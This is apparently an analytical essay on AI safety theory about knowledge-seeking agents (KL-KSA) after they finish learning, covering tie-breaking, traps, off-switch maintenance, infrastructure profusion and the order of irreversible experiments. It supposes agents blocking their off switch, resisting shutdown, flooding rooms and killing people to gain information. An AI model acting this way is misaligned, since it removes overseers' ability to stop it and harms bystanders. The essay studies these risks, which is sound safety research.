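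The argument doesn't extend to entropy-seeking agents. Once the Shannon agent had found the dispenser in Aslanides's maze, it could collect 0.81 bits of noise per step indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted total of its future noise stays at 81 bits for as long as it runs, so it would have a permanent reason to keep people away from the dispenser and from its own off switch.

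### How rarely aimless steps make a plan

The first two arguments leave the agent without a motive, but it still acts. A third argument is that actions chosen at random hardly ever add up to anything elaborate. Suppose that at each step the agent picks one of five actions with equal probability, as the finished learner in the simulation did, and that some harmful outcome requires 20 particular actions in a row. The chance that the agent performs them on a given attempt is

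(1/5)²⁰ ≈ 1 in 95 trillion

Every step begins a new attempt, so the agent has 181 chances in a run of 200 steps, which raises the probability to about 1 in 530 billion. The table gives the probability for plans of different lengths and the average wait for an agent that takes one step per second. The wait can be up to a quarter longer if the sequence repeats itself.

| Particular actions in a row | Chance per attempt | Average wait at one step per second |
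|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 5 | 5 seconds |
| 5 | 1 in 3,125 | 52 minutes |
| 10 | 1 in 9.8 million | 113 days |
| 20 | 1 in 95 trillion | 3 million years |

An agent that took a million actions per second would need about three years on average to complete the 20-action sequence. Each additional action multiplies the average time by five, so a 30-action sequence would take about 30 million years.

The odds also depend on how many sequences lead to the same harm. If the agent has to reach a spot ten tiles right and ten tiles down on an open floor, it can make those 20 moves in any of 184,756 orders. The chance that its next 20 steps take it there is about 1 in 516 million. Intricate tasks allow less variation, because most steps work only if the right ones came before.

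Random steps also tend to undo one another. On an open floor, an agent that chooses at random among four moves and standing still will typically be about 13 tiles from its starting point after 200 steps, whereas a purposeful agent could be 200 tiles away. A wandering agent won't look for a way around an obstacle such as a locked door, and will get through only if it happens to take the right actions. Resisting shutdown would usually take a sequence of well-chosen steps too, so the agent is unlikely to stop a person from switching it off.

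### What the arguments assume

The case for harmlessness rests on three assumptions.

The remaining value must be exactly zero, not just small. Under the shutdown argument, a small remaining value gives the agent only a small reason to resist, but an agent that calculates exactly will act on a small reason when nothing outweighs it. If it would lose 0.001 bits by being shut down and nothing by blocking the switch, it will block the switch. The argument from aimless steps also depends on an exact tie, because an agent that still values its actions differently doesn't choose at random. Over an unlimited horizon, a value of exactly zero is permanent if the real environment is in the model class, because no observation the agent could make would change its beliefs.

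The agent must also break ties at random, independently at each step. Only the third argument depends on this assumption, but it fails without it, because its calculation multiplies the probabilities of 20 independent choices. An agent that broke ties by continuing with its previous plan could carry out a long sequence without luck.

The last assumption is that serious harm takes a long, coherent plan. If a single irreversible step were enough, a randomly acting agent would take it within seconds, as the first row of the table shows. The first two arguments rely on the same assumption, because they rule out only a motive for harm, and an agent might still cause harm without one.

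| Assumption | Arguments that need it | Status in the gridworld simulation |
|---|---|---|
| The remaining value is exactly zero | Shutdown, aimless steps | Met with the location model, once the agent had found the dispenser |
| The agent breaks ties afresh at random at each step | Aimless steps | Met |
| Serious harm takes a long, coherent plan | All three | Not tested |

The first assumption failed for the model that treated each tile as a separate unknown, because some uncertainty always remained. The second held because the program planned again at every step and chose at random among the best actions. The third went untested because the maze apparently contained nothing that the agent could damage.

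## The view that indifference removes restraint

An agent with no reason to act also has no reason to refrain from acting. The case for harmlessness starts from the fact that a knowledge seeker that has finished learning loses nothing by being shut down. But it also loses nothing by falling into a trap, wrecking a laboratory or killing the people around it. This view requires only that the agent had a reason to be careful while it was learning and no longer has one, not that it would want to do harm.

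### What a trap costs the agent

Orseau and colleagues write in the abstract of their 2013 paper that KL-KSA "avoids taking actions leading to inescapable traps." In his interview with MIRI, Orseau described a trap as a place where the agent's observations would be the same whatever it did. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), Cohen, Catt and Hutter similarly suggest defining a reward-seeking agent's destruction as the point after which its observations and rewards no longer depend on its actions.

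The same calculation that gives the loss from shutdown explains why the agent avoids the trap. The agent would learn nothing more inside the trap, so by entering it loses the whole remaining value, V\*. If it would learn something while entering, the loss is smaller by that amount. An action that leads to the trap with probability p, and otherwise leaves everything as it was, has an expected loss of pV\*.

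Suppose the room with the sixteen boxes also has a lever that floods it permanently. By pulling the lever, the agent would lose as much information as it would from immediate shutdown, because an agent that values only information cannot distinguish between the two events. That loss falls from 4 bits at the start to zero once the agent has found the prize. Orseau's example of an agent's death is an anvil that falls on its body and destroys its sensors and effectors. A knowledge seeker still looking for the prize would step out of the way, but one that had already found it would have no reason to prefer moving to staying where it was.

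A pure knowledge seeker that calculates exactly behaves the same however little it stands to lose, until that amount reaches zero. If the agent's score also depends on anything else, the size of the loss matters. Suppose the designer wants to save battery power and deducts 0.05 bits from the score when the agent walks around a weak patch of floor, and that walking across it carries a 1 in 10 chance of falling through. The detour is then worthwhile only while the agent has more than 0.5 bits left to gain. An agent with a lead of five readings from the noisy sensor has at most 0.011 bits left to gain, so it would walk straight across even if the floor were certain to give way.

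A trapped agent and a fully informed one both end up assigning zero value to every action available to them. The fully informed agent can still open doors and pull levers, and even a trapped agent may be able to do damage. For example, a robot whose sensors have all permanently failed is trapped in Orseau's sense, because it observes the same blank whatever it does, but it can still move its arms.

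KL-KSA learns to predict even the results of actions it doesn't take, so a finished learner may know exactly what the lever does without ever having pulled it. If its model of the room includes people, it will also know that the flood would drown them. Even with this knowledge, it would value pulling the lever exactly as much as leaving it alone.

### Whether curiosity protects people

In a Fox News interview in April 2023, a few months before he launched the AI company xAI, Elon Musk argued that an AI that cares about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because humans are an interesting part of the universe.

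For a knowledge-seeking agent, one can put a number on this protection. It is the information that the agent would forgo if people were gone:

protection = V\*(with people) − V\*(without people)

This number is positive while the agent still has a lot to learn about people and can learn it only from living ones. Killing everyone would then be a serious mistake by the agent's own standard, and Musk's argument holds. Orseau's interview offers some further support. He thought that KL-KSA would probably not concentrate on one source of information for too long, and might explore elsewhere before coming back. Such an agent would have a reason to keep people alive even while it was studying something else.

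But the protection covers only information that the agent can't get another way. Suppose living people could settle three questions worth 1 bit each, and an archive could settle two of the same questions. Losing the people would then deprive the agent of 1 bit, not 3.

The number of people the agent needs also matters. Suppose it wants to know what share of the population has a certain trait, and initially considers every share from 0 to 100% equally likely. Examining the first person is worth 0.28 bits to it, the thousandth about 0.0007 bits, and the millionth less than a millionth of a bit. Such a question would protect a sample of people much better than it would protect everyone. The protection would cover more people if each person were a separate unknown, like the tiles in the second gridworld model.

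People could keep surprising KL-KSA with new songs and inventions without teaching it anything. If all its remaining hypotheses give the same odds for what the next song will be, it learns nothing from the song, just as it learns nothing from a throw of a die that it knows to be fair. Even when it can learn from a new song, the entropy of its prior limits how much it can expect to learn from all the songs that people will ever write.

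An entropy-seeking agent might never lose interest in people, but that interest would give them little protection. People would have to be very unpredictable to provide as much entropy as a television that yields 8 bits of noise at every step.

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an essay on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares address the general hope behind Musk's claim, though they do not mention him. The two, who think superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity, argue that a capable AI need not value discovery for its own sake. It could instead estimate how useful a piece of information would be for its other goals, and investigate when the estimate is high enough. They compare this to a chess player, who can protect pawns when it helps to win the game without being attached to them. They also think an AI that started with a drive to explore might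 replace it with this more efficient calculation.

This objection applies to the AI systems that developers might build, not to a knowledge-seeking agent, which by definition values information for its own sake. But Musk's safeguard depends on such a motive, and developers would have to know how to create one and make it last.

Another example in the essay is closer to the knowledge seeker's situation. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat cheesecake, the tastier the better, and has a billion galaxies to make it from. It might spend its first million years, and the resources of one galaxy, trying every plausible kind of cheesecake without repeating one, and during that time it would appear to love variety. Once the expected gains from further experiments became infinitesimal, it would turn the remaining galaxies into copies of the best cheesecake it had found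 and never try anything new again.

A knowledge seeker could study people as thoroughly as the cheesecake eater and lose interest as completely. But unlike the cheesecake eater, which has another use for the galaxies, a knowledge seeker with nothing left to learn about anything has no other use for the space and materials that people occupy, so it has no reason to clear people away.

It could have such a reason earlier, though, because it may finish learning about people long before it finishes learning about everything else. Suppose that it has nothing more to learn from the inhabitants of a town, and that the town stands on the only good site for a detector that would yield 0.5 bits. If the inhabitants won't move and the agent can't build around them, then

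protection = V\*(with people) − V\*(without people) = −0.5 bits

When the agent is curious only about other things, it gains by getting rid of people. Late in its life it loses this motive too, but people still have no protection from harm. On this view, people would be safest while the agent was still curious about them, in the most danger when it was curious only about other things, and somewhere in between late in its life.

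### An off switch that the agent has no reason to maintain

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares and co-authors looked for ways to make an AI let its designers switch it off. One method they examined is to compensate the agent when someone presses the off switch, by giving it as much utility as it would have expected if nobody had pressed it. The agent then gains nothing by preventing or causing the press. They found that such an agent also has no reason to keep the switch working, or to make sure that any machines it builds will obey the switch.

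A knowledge-seeking agent that has finished learning is indifferent to being switched off, even without compensation. So if the cable to its off switch comes loose, the agent has no reason to plug it back in, or even to step over the cable if it runs across the floor.

The finished learner is safer in one respect than the agent in *Corrigibility*. That agent still has an ordinary goal, so it might disable the switch on purpose to save a little time or material. The finished learner has no goal that a broken switch could serve, so it would break the switch only by accident, and it has no reason to stop anyone from repairing the damage. The switch's reliability therefore depends on whether the people who maintain it notice and repair any damage before they need to use it.

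### How soon a random agent does something irreversible

How much harm an unrestrained agent would do depends on how easily a single step can cause it. If each step carries an independent chance p of something irreversible, the chance that nothing irreversible happens in n steps is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001 and n = 5,000, this is about 0.7%. The table gives the corresponding figure for other cases. Its shortest period is the length of a run in the gridworld simulation, and its longest is a day for an agent that takes one step per second.

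| Chance of irreversible harm per step | No harm in 200 steps | No harm in 5,000 steps | No harm in 86,400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 82% | 0.7% | practically 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 61% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.98% | 99.5% | 92% |

A chance of 1 in 1,000 is plausible for an agent that acts at random. The agent would only need to have five actions, one of which was irreversible at one step in every 200. In the room with the lever, the chance is much higher. The agent would never pull the lever while searching for the prize, but once it has found the prize and chooses at random among the sixteen boxes and the lever, it will pull the lever after 17 steps on average and has only a 0.2% chance of leaving it alone for 100 steps.

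These figures assume that the agent breaks ties at random. An agent that stood still whenever its options were tied would never pull the lever. The figures also assume that the danger is spread evenly over time. A wandering agent might spend thousands of steps far from anything fragile and then many steps in a row beside it, so the actual wait could be much shorter or longer than the average.

Short tests would miss many of these dangers. The gridworld simulation ran each agent 50 times for 200 steps, or 10,000 steps in all. If a finished learner took 10,000 steps without doing anything irreversible, a tester could be 95% confident only that the chance per step was below about 3 in 10,000. At that upper limit, an agent taking one step per second would do something irreversible after a little under an hour on average.

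The maze in that simulation apparently held no such danger, and Cohen and his co-authors say this gap is common. Much of the research on reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can always get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. They warn that methods designed under this assumption may fail catastrophically in the real world, where some mistakes are permanent.

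Their main theorem concerns reward-seeking agents that are guaranteed to eventually perform optimally in any computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, in case something it has given up on turns out to be better. It could safely stop exploring only if its environment offered nearly the maximum reward forever, and the theorem assumes that the real environment does not. Cohen and his co-authors prove that any event will then either happen or become inaccessible, which roughly means that the agent can no longer bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent will end up either destroyed or so limited that it can't destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation.

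The theorem doesn't cover knowledge seekers, but a finished learner that acts at random reaches a similar end by a simpler route. Suppose that the agent repeatedly gets an opportunity to cause some event by taking k particular actions in a row, and that these actions would succeed with a probability of at least ε. If it has m actions to choose from at each step, it will cause the event at each separate opportunity with a probability of at least

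ε / mᵏ

The chance of the event at each opportunity may be tiny, but it doesn't shrink over time. If the opportunities never end, the event will eventually happen with probability 1, though an intricate plan could take millions of years.

This agent also differs from a reward seeker that explores. Cohen and his co-authors describe a reward seeker that repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by how likely it considers each one, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. As it learns, it tries clearly bad policies less often. A knowledge seeker that has finished learning and breaks ties at random keeps taking the worst available action as often as any other.

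The chance of harm per step also depends on what counts as a step. In the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Alexander Pan and colleagues published in 2023, an agent plays 134 text-based adventure games with more than half a million scenes in total. At each step it chooses from a menu of actions that the game's author wrote. The benchmark tracks how often the agent behaves unethically, how much it harms other characters and how much power it seeks. It reports each result as a percentage of a random agent's result.

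The random agent scores 100% by construction, so its score doesn't show how harmful its behavior is in absolute terms. But it must do a fair amount of harm, or it would be useless as a point of comparison. This is probably because each option on the menu is a complete action. Attacking a guard takes a single choice in such a game, whereas a robot choosing random joint movements would hardly ever manage it. The results may therefore apply more to agents that choose among ready-made commands than to agents that choose among small physical movements.

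### The reach that an agent keeps from its learning

Those who defend an agent that has finished learning can reply that many reinforcement learners also act more or less at random at the start of training, usually with little harm. A simulated robot, for example, flails about and falls over. Random behavior might also be harmless once the agent has almost nothing left to learn.

This comparison is flawed because the agent may be far more powerful at the end. A knowledge seeker gathers tools because they help it learn. It might fetch a crowbar to open a nailed box. To answer harder questions, it might build laboratories, write software or take control of other machines. When it has nothing left to learn, it has no reason either to keep these things or to give them up.

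Tools of this kind can turn a long plan into a single step. Suppose an agent presses random keys on a keyboard with 30 keys, and some harmful command is ten characters long. The chance that its next ten keystrokes spell the command is about 1 in 590 trillion. But if the agent needed the command for an experiment while it was learning, and put it on a menu of twenty items, a random choice from the menu will run the command 1 time in 20.

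How much power the agent ends up with depends on how hard its environment was to learn. Finding a prize in one of sixteen unlocked boxes takes no equipment and leaves the agent as weak as it was before. An agent that had learned nearly everything it could about the physical world would probably have needed a great deal of equipment to do it. A finished learner would therefore be most dangerous in the environments that take the most power to learn.

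Some of this reach would wear away. An agent that acts at random will sooner or later drop the crowbar, and it won't recharge its batteries or repair its machines except by luck. It could well disable itself before doing any serious damage. Other kinds need no upkeep. A door the agent has unlocked stays unlocked, and software it has installed on other computers may keep running for years.

The argument that aimless steps rarely make a plan can also count against an agent that has finished learning, because preventing harm sometimes takes a plan too. Suppose the agent's last experiment used a furnace, and shutting it down safely takes 20 specific actions in order. While the agent was still learning, it would have carried them out, because a fire would have destroyed equipment it needed. Once it has its answer, it loses nothing if the laboratory burns down. If it now acts at random, its chance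 of completing the shutdown on any given attempt is 1 in 95 trillion. If it stands still, it will never complete it. Someone else who knew the procedure would have to shut the furnace down.

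## The view that leftover information still steers the agent

Both earlier views assume that all of the agent's actions have a value of exactly zero. This is true in the room with the sixteen boxes, but in most environments the agent still has some uncertainty it could reduce. An agent that computes its values exactly will act on this uncertainty, however small, so it never becomes aimless. It keeps pursuing ever smaller amounts of information, and how much harm it does depends on where the remaining information is.

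### Why the size of a preference makes no difference

A strict maximizer always takes the action with the highest value. Dividing every value by a million doesn't change the order of the actions, so the agent makes the same choice. It pursues the last millionth of a bit exactly as it pursued the first bit. Only a competing goal could make a gain too small to pursue, and a pure knowledge seeker has no other goals.

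The agent expects to gain roughly a millionth of a bit by testing a belief that has 1 chance in 26 million of being wrong. Suppose it has found the prize, and its only remaining doubt is whether somebody has disconnected the lever that floods the room, to which it gives 1 chance in 26 million. It can settle the question by pulling the lever, but not by doing nothing. A finished learner that broke ties at random would pull the lever sooner or later. If this agent discounts the future at all, it will pull the lever at the next step, although it expects the flood to drown everyone in the room.

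A small amount of leftover information can also lead the agent to protect the room. If the agent had a second doubt, worth two millionths of a bit, that it could settle only in a dry room, it would leave the lever alone until it had settled that doubt. It would also avoid traps and resist shutdown, as it did when it had 4 bits to gain.

Scale does affect how some other agents behave. The reward seeker that Cohen and colleagues designed follows a plan of m exploratory steps with a probability proportional to the information it expects from the plan, up to a cap of 1/(m²(m + 1)). For gains too small to reach the cap, dividing every gain by a million makes the agent explore a million times less often. The same division would not change KL-KSA's behavior, because KL-KSA compares gains only with one another.

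### Where the leftovers come from

Some leftover information concerns the future. Aslanides's hypothesis that emeralds will turn blue after next Tuesday cannot be tested before Wednesday. If the agent gives it 1 chance in a million, looking at an emerald on Wednesday is worth about 0.00002 bits. When nothing else is left to learn, this is enough to make the agent keep an emerald, a camera and itself in good order until then. A similar hypothesis about the following week will then give it a reason to carry on. The agent's behavior late in life may therefore depend on possibilities that a person would dismiss.

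Other leftovers come from quantities that the agent can measure ever more precisely. Suppose it has a coin that may be biased, and that it initially considers every chance of heads from 0 to 100% equally likely. After n tosses, the expected gain from the next toss is about

1/(2n) nats

where a nat is about 1.44 bits. The divergence formula shows why. Let p be the share of heads so far. A hypothesis that puts the chance of heads at θ diverges from the mixture's prediction by about (θ − p)²/(2p(1 − p)) nats. After n tosses the average of (θ − p)² under the agent's posterior is about p(1 − p)/n. Dividing the one by the other leaves 1/(2n).

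The gain tends to zero, but the total does not level off. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows beyond any limit, and so does half of it.

| Tosses so far | Expected gain from the next toss (bits) | Expected gain from all tosses so far (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.007 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.00007 | 6.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000007 | 9.4 |

Each further 3.3 bits takes a hundred times as many tosses. If the agent has tossed one coin 100 times and another 10,000 times, the next toss of the first coin is worth a hundred times as much as the next toss of the second. The agent will toss the first coin about 9,900 times, until it has tossed both equally often, and then split its tosses between them, never preferring to stop.

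Whether this agent ever reaches late life depends on how far ahead it plans. With a discount factor of 0.99, it does, because the remaining value after 10,000 tosses is about 0.007 bits and still falling. An agent that doesn't discount, and always plans as far ahead as it has already lived, never reaches late life. Doubling the number of tosses is always worth half a bit, whether from 100 to 200 or from a million to two million, so its remaining value never falls below half a bit.

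The entropy limit doesn't apply to this coin, because a prior spread evenly over a continuous range of biases has infinite entropy. If the agent considered only whole percentages, it would have 101 hypotheses and could gain at most 6.7 bits. The gains would follow the 1/(2n) rule until the agent could tell neighboring percentages apart, and then shrink much faster.

The simulated knowledge seeker had leftover information of this kind in the gridworld with independent tiles. In the run that Aslanides illustrates, the agent first reached the dispenser at step 72. He describes it as still motivated to explore at step 200, long after it had visited every reachable tile. The strength of that motive can be calculated from the estimate the agent used for empty tiles, assuming it began by treating every reward rate as equally likely. Another visit to the same tile would be worth about 0.05 bits after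 ten visits without a reward, and about 0.006 bits after a hundred.

As evidence that leftovers keep a knowledge seeker going, this is modest, because differences this small are easily lost in the planner's sampling errors.

### Priors with infinite entropy

A prior can have infinite entropy even when each of its hypotheses has a positive probability. Suppose a cabinet contains unrelated yes-or-no questions, and the agent can answer one per step. The cabinet contains 2 questions with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each case adds 1 bit to the expected total, and there are infinitely many cases, so the agent expects an infinite amount of information even though the number of questions is certain to be finite.

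Universal priors, which weight every computable environment by its simplicity, have the same property. Tadaki (2008) proved in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability* that the entropy of any such distribution is infinite. His proof concerns probabilities over binary strings, which can also serve as labels for environments. If an item whose shortest program has length K gets weight 2⁻ᴷ, the entropy is essentially the sum of K × 2⁻ᴷ over all items.

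The proof is by contradiction. Suppose this sum were a finite number d. Dividing each term by d would give a new set of weights that add up to 1 and that a program could approximate from below. A universal distribution has to match every such set to within some constant factor c, so K/d could never exceed c. But K has no upper limit, because only finitely many items have short programs, so the sum can't be finite.

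For an agent with such a prior, the total information available over an endless life may be infinite. Leike notes this in his thesis and gives two remedies, discounting and a prior with finite entropy. His definitions avoid the problem by having the agent plan only up to a fixed step. With 1,000 steps left, the agent in front of the cabinet expects about 11 bits from its questions, because it can answer at most 1,000 of them, even if there are a million.

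A finite horizon or a discount makes the values finite at every step but not the entropy, so the earlier bound on how long the remaining value can stay above a given level no longer applies. Only a different prior restores that bound, such as the steeper one that Cohen and colleagues chose, which multiplies K in the exponent by slightly more than 1. With a factor of 1.01, the terms of the sum become K × 2^(−0.01K) × 2⁻ᴷ. Since K × 2^(−0.01K) never exceeds about 53 and the weights 2⁻ᴷ add up to at most 1, the entropy is finite.

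The agent can eventually stop being surprised even if the entropy is infinite. If the real environment has a prior weight of w, the mixture assigns every sequence of percepts at least w times the probability that the real environment does. The divergence between the two over the whole future is therefore at most log₂(1/w) bits. Cohen and colleagues credit Orseau and colleagues with proving that this divergence has a limit as the future grows longer. If the shortest program for the real environment is 1,000 bits long, the agent's predictions can fall short by about 1,000 bits in total. The entropy is infinite because it is an average over all the environments the agent might be in, and rare, complicated ones dominate that average.

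Such hypotheses also make the agent's late life less stable. Leike notes that a knowledge seeker's value can rise from one step to the next and that the change is unbounded, whereas for his reward seekers it lies between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent that has learned nearly everything assigns a one-in-a-billion probability to a hidden archive containing a million bits. The archive adds only 0.001 bits to the agent's remaining value, but if the agent finds it, that value jumps to a million bits.

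### Why irreversible experiments come last

An optimal agent chooses the order in which it learns things, and so determines what is left to learn at the end.

Suppose four experiments are left, each worth 1 bit. The agent can undo three of them, so doing one never prevents it from doing the others. The fourth is behind a door that locks permanently once the agent goes through, and there is nothing else to learn on the far side. If the agent goes through the door first, it gains 1 bit in total. If it does one of the other experiments first, it gains 2 bits, and if it does all three first, it gains 4.

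The same holds for any number of experiments. If a plan has the agent use the door while k other experiments are still undone, an agent with enough time and no discounting can gain k bits by doing those experiments first. It loses nothing by waiting, because the bit behind the door will still be there. So under these conditions, no optimal plan has the agent use the door before the other experiments are done.

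Nor does an optimal plan leave the door out. Once the other three experiments are done, staying in the room is worth nothing and the door is worth 1 bit. An undiscounted agent with a fixed last step will therefore save its irreversible experiments for the end and then perform them. (Without a last step, waiting costs it nothing, so its values don't determine when it goes, and it could put the door off forever.)

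Many experiments destroy the thing they study. An agent can measure a bridge in many ways without damaging it, but it has to break the bridge to find out exactly what load it can bear. A knowledge-seeking agent will preserve the bridge while there are other things to learn from it. Once the breaking load is the only question left, the agent will break the bridge, even if people are on it. Similarly, it would protect people while it could still learn from them alive, but not once the only experiments left were ones that would kill them.

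The derivation also qualifies the claim by Orseau and colleagues that KL-KSA avoids inescapable traps. The agent avoids a trap as long as it has more to learn by staying out than by entering. If entering the trap yields the last piece of information, then entering has the higher value under the agent's definition of value.

A cautious record is therefore weak evidence about what such an agent will do later. The agent could do nothing irreversible for years only because it had other experiments to do first.

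### How discounting and doubts about the door change the order

If the agent discounts the future, waiting has a cost. Suppose the experiment behind the door is worth D bits, the others are worth 1 bit each, and each takes one step. By doing one of the others first, the agent gains 1 bit now and receives γD instead of D from the door. It goes through the door first if

D > 1/(1 − γ)

The comparison does not depend on the number of other experiments. With γ = 0.9, the agent goes through the door at once if it expects to learn more than 10 bits there, and with γ = 0.99 the threshold rises to 100 bits. A patient agent is therefore careful for longer, while an impatient one may destroy a great deal of information to get a large amount quickly.

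The rule also determines when the agent gives up on an experiment with diminishing returns. Suppose it has the coin and a door with 1 bit behind it, and γ = 0.99. Delaying the door by one step reduces its discounted value by 0.01 bits. Only about the first 72 tosses are worth more than that, so the agent then goes through the door and never tosses the coin again. An undiscounted agent with a fixed lifetime would toss the coin for as long as it could and use the door in its final step.

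An agent that discounts is less careful when it is unsure whether the door really locks. If the door has a 10% chance of locking, an agent that doesn't discount expects 3.7 bits from going through it first and 4 from going through it last, so it still waits. With γ = 0.99, though, the door needs to offer only about 11 bits, instead of 100, for the agent to go through it first. An agent whose hypotheses all treat the door as ordinary sees no risk and has no reason to leave it until last.

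The agent may also doubt that the door will stay available. If there is a 1% chance at each step that somebody will brick it up, the agent loses an expected 1% of D for each step it waits, as it would with a discount factor of 0.99. People who slowly close off a dangerous experiment therefore give the agent a reason to run it sooner.

Shutdown has a similar effect. A constant 1% chance of shutdown at each step works like a discount of 0.99. An agent that expected to run for another year might have waited a year to go through the door. But if it learns that people will switch it off in ten steps and it can't prevent this, it will do the other three experiments and go through the door within those ten steps.

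### Bostrom's paperclip counter

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a related problem in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that an AI told to make a million paperclips would have no reason to halt after making them, even though the finite target is meant to keep it from turning everything it can reach into paperclips. His argument was that a reasonable AI never assigns exactly zero probability to having failed, so counting the paperclips again has a slightly higher expected utility than halting. He allowed for exceptions, such as an AI with a special kind of motivation or one whose goal penalizes very wide-ranging effects on the world.

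*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, makes the same point with only ten paperclips. It calls this an example of "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI diverts most resources to infrastructure for its goal, at people's expense. The damage comes from building better instruments and more computers to improve the count. An agent that places no value on the materials for anything else will keep building them.

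Bostrom's argument also relies on the agent pursuing a gain no matter how small. Suppose each recount has a 90% chance of revealing any shortfall. Each recount that reveals none makes the next one worth about a tenth as much. The tenth recount is then worth about a billionth of the first, but a strict maximizer will still do it if the alternative is worth nothing.

A knowledge seeker is in a similar position once it has nearly finished learning. With a lead of five readings from the noisy sensor, it can gain at most 0.011 more bits about where the prize is. If it discounts the future or has little time left, a larger sensor that located the prize sooner would be worth some fraction of that. The agent would clear people out of its way to gain that fraction, as in the earlier case of the town and the detector.

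The paperclip maker has reason to guard its million paperclips, because losing one would mean failing its goal. A knowledge seeker keeps an object intact only while the object can still teach it something or help it learn about something else. Unlike the paperclip maker, it would run a test that destroyed all the paperclips if that were the only way to learn more.

A knowledge seeker can also investigate anything in its environment on which its hypotheses still differ, whereas a paperclip maker needs to check only its count and whatever could make that count wrong.

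### Whether a real planner would notice

One objection is that no real agent computes the values of its actions exactly. If its errors are larger than the differences between those values, the differences can't guide it, and it can't tell the lever with a millionth of a bit behind it from a lever with nothing behind it.

Leike and Hutter's work on what a program can compute gives this objection some support. They prove that a program can approach a policy within ε of the best. But once the information left to gain is smaller than ε, every policy meets that standard, so the proof guarantees nothing about what the agent does then.

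An agent could fail to collect even a substantial amount of leftover information. Suppose it has tossed the coin 10,000 times and has 10,000 steps left. Tossing until the end would give it half a bit. Resting for one step before carrying on would lose it only one toss, or about 0.00004 bits. A planner that can't detect so small a loss may rest at that step and at every step after it, and so never toss the coin again.

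But ε can change during the agent's life. Leike and Hutter also describe a reward seeker based on Lattimore's BayesExp, an agent that switches to seeking knowledge whenever the remaining value exceeds a threshold. In their version, the threshold shrinks toward zero over time, and while exploring, the agent follows a policy that comes within half the current threshold of the best one. A program can approach this behavior too. Any fixed amount of information eventually exceeds the threshold, although the share of steps the agent spends exploring goes to zero.

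An irreversible experiment may also be worth far more than a millionth of a bit. In the one-way door example, the agent's last experiment was worth as much as each of the others. An optimal agent postpones an experiment because of what it would destroy, however much it would reveal. The objection is therefore strongest against leftovers that shrink as the agent works on them, such as the coin's bias, and weakest against large experiments that the agent has put off.

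### Whether information ever runs out

Another objection is that late life may never come, because the world keeps changing and the agent always has something new to learn. Cohen and colleagues point out that many environments never repeat. A chatbot, for example, never finds the person it is talking to in the same state twice. They also mention programs that prove theorems.

However, KL-KSA learns only where its hypotheses disagree, so new situations don't necessarily give it more to learn. If its prior has finite entropy, the entropy limit holds even in a world that never stops changing. The proof that exploration dies out for Cohen and colleagues' agent also covers such worlds.

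Whether a changing world supplies information depends on how the agent's model class describes it. Suppose that every morning somebody puts either a red or a blue ball into a new box. One agent treats every possible infinite sequence of colors as a separate environment and considers them all equally likely. It gains 1 bit of information about which environment it is in from every box, forever. A second agent has a single hypothesis, that a fair coin decides the color each morning, and gains no information from any box. Both agents see the same balls and predict red with a probability of one half every morning, whatever they have seen before, so the difference in information comes only from their model classes.

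The first agent's prior has infinite entropy, which it needs in order to expect a bit a day forever. An agent with a universal prior falls between the two. It has a separate hypothesis for every sequence that a program could generate, and another for the fair coin. If the colors follow a program, the agent will in effect work out which one and then have nothing left to learn from the boxes. If they are random, the fair-coin hypothesis will eventually outweigh those that predict particular sequences, and the agent will treat the colors as noise.

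An endless supply of information would make an agent like the first one safer in some ways. With γ = 0.99 and 1 bit from every box, it wouldn't give up the boxes for less than 100 bits. It would leave the lever alone if a flood would put an end to the boxes, and it would have a reason to protect the person who fills them. But it would have this reason to protect only what the supply depends on. It would also lose 100 bits if it were shut down on any day, so unlike a knowledge seeker that runs out of things to learn, it would always have a reason to resist being switched off.

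## What selects an action when values are nearly equal

A knowledge-seeking agent with almost nothing left to learn still has to act, although its goal gives it little or no reason to prefer one action to another. The calculations for and against harmlessness mostly assumed that the agent makes a new random choice at every step, and the case for leftover information assumed a planner that makes no errors, but the agent's definition guarantees neither assumption. Its actions also depend on the programmer's tie-breaking rule, errors in its estimates and, in some designs, its habits.

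### Rules for exact ties

A new random draw at every step produced the random walk in Aslanides's maze. Ring and Orseau's rule, which takes the first action on a list, produces endless repetition. *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2025) requires a fixed deterministic rule for resolving ties but does not specify which one.

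With a fixed list, the order of the actions strongly affects what the agent does. In the maze, an agent whose list began with "left" would walk left until it met a wall, then push against it for the rest of the run. In the room with the lever, an agent would flood the room as soon as it had found the prize if "pull the lever" came first on its list, and would never touch the lever if any other action came first.

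Another rule is to draw one whole policy at random when the tie begins, and keep it. Whether this produces coherent behavior depends on which policies the agent draws from. A policy gives an action for every history, and no history occurs twice, because each is one step longer than the last. If every possible policy is equally likely, the actions at successive steps are independent, and the agent walks at random just as if it had drawn a new action at each step.

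If the agent instead draws only from policies that assign one fixed action to each tile of the maze, it will soon get stuck in a loop. On each new tile, there is a 1 in 5 chance that the assigned action is to stand still, and a 1 in 5 chance that it leads straight back to the previous tile. Either one traps the agent, so it visits at most three tiles on average, including its starting tile.

To behave coherently, the agent has to pick a goal at random and then plan for it. The Thompson sampling agent, a reward seeker that acts on randomly picked hypotheses, does something similar, and Cohen and colleagues note that it keeps to each hypothesis for longer and longer intervals. A finished knowledge seeker can't copy this exactly, because its remaining hypotheses all agree and it expects no information under any of them. But a programmer could have it pick a goal, such as a tile to stand on,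 at random from a list whenever its values tie.

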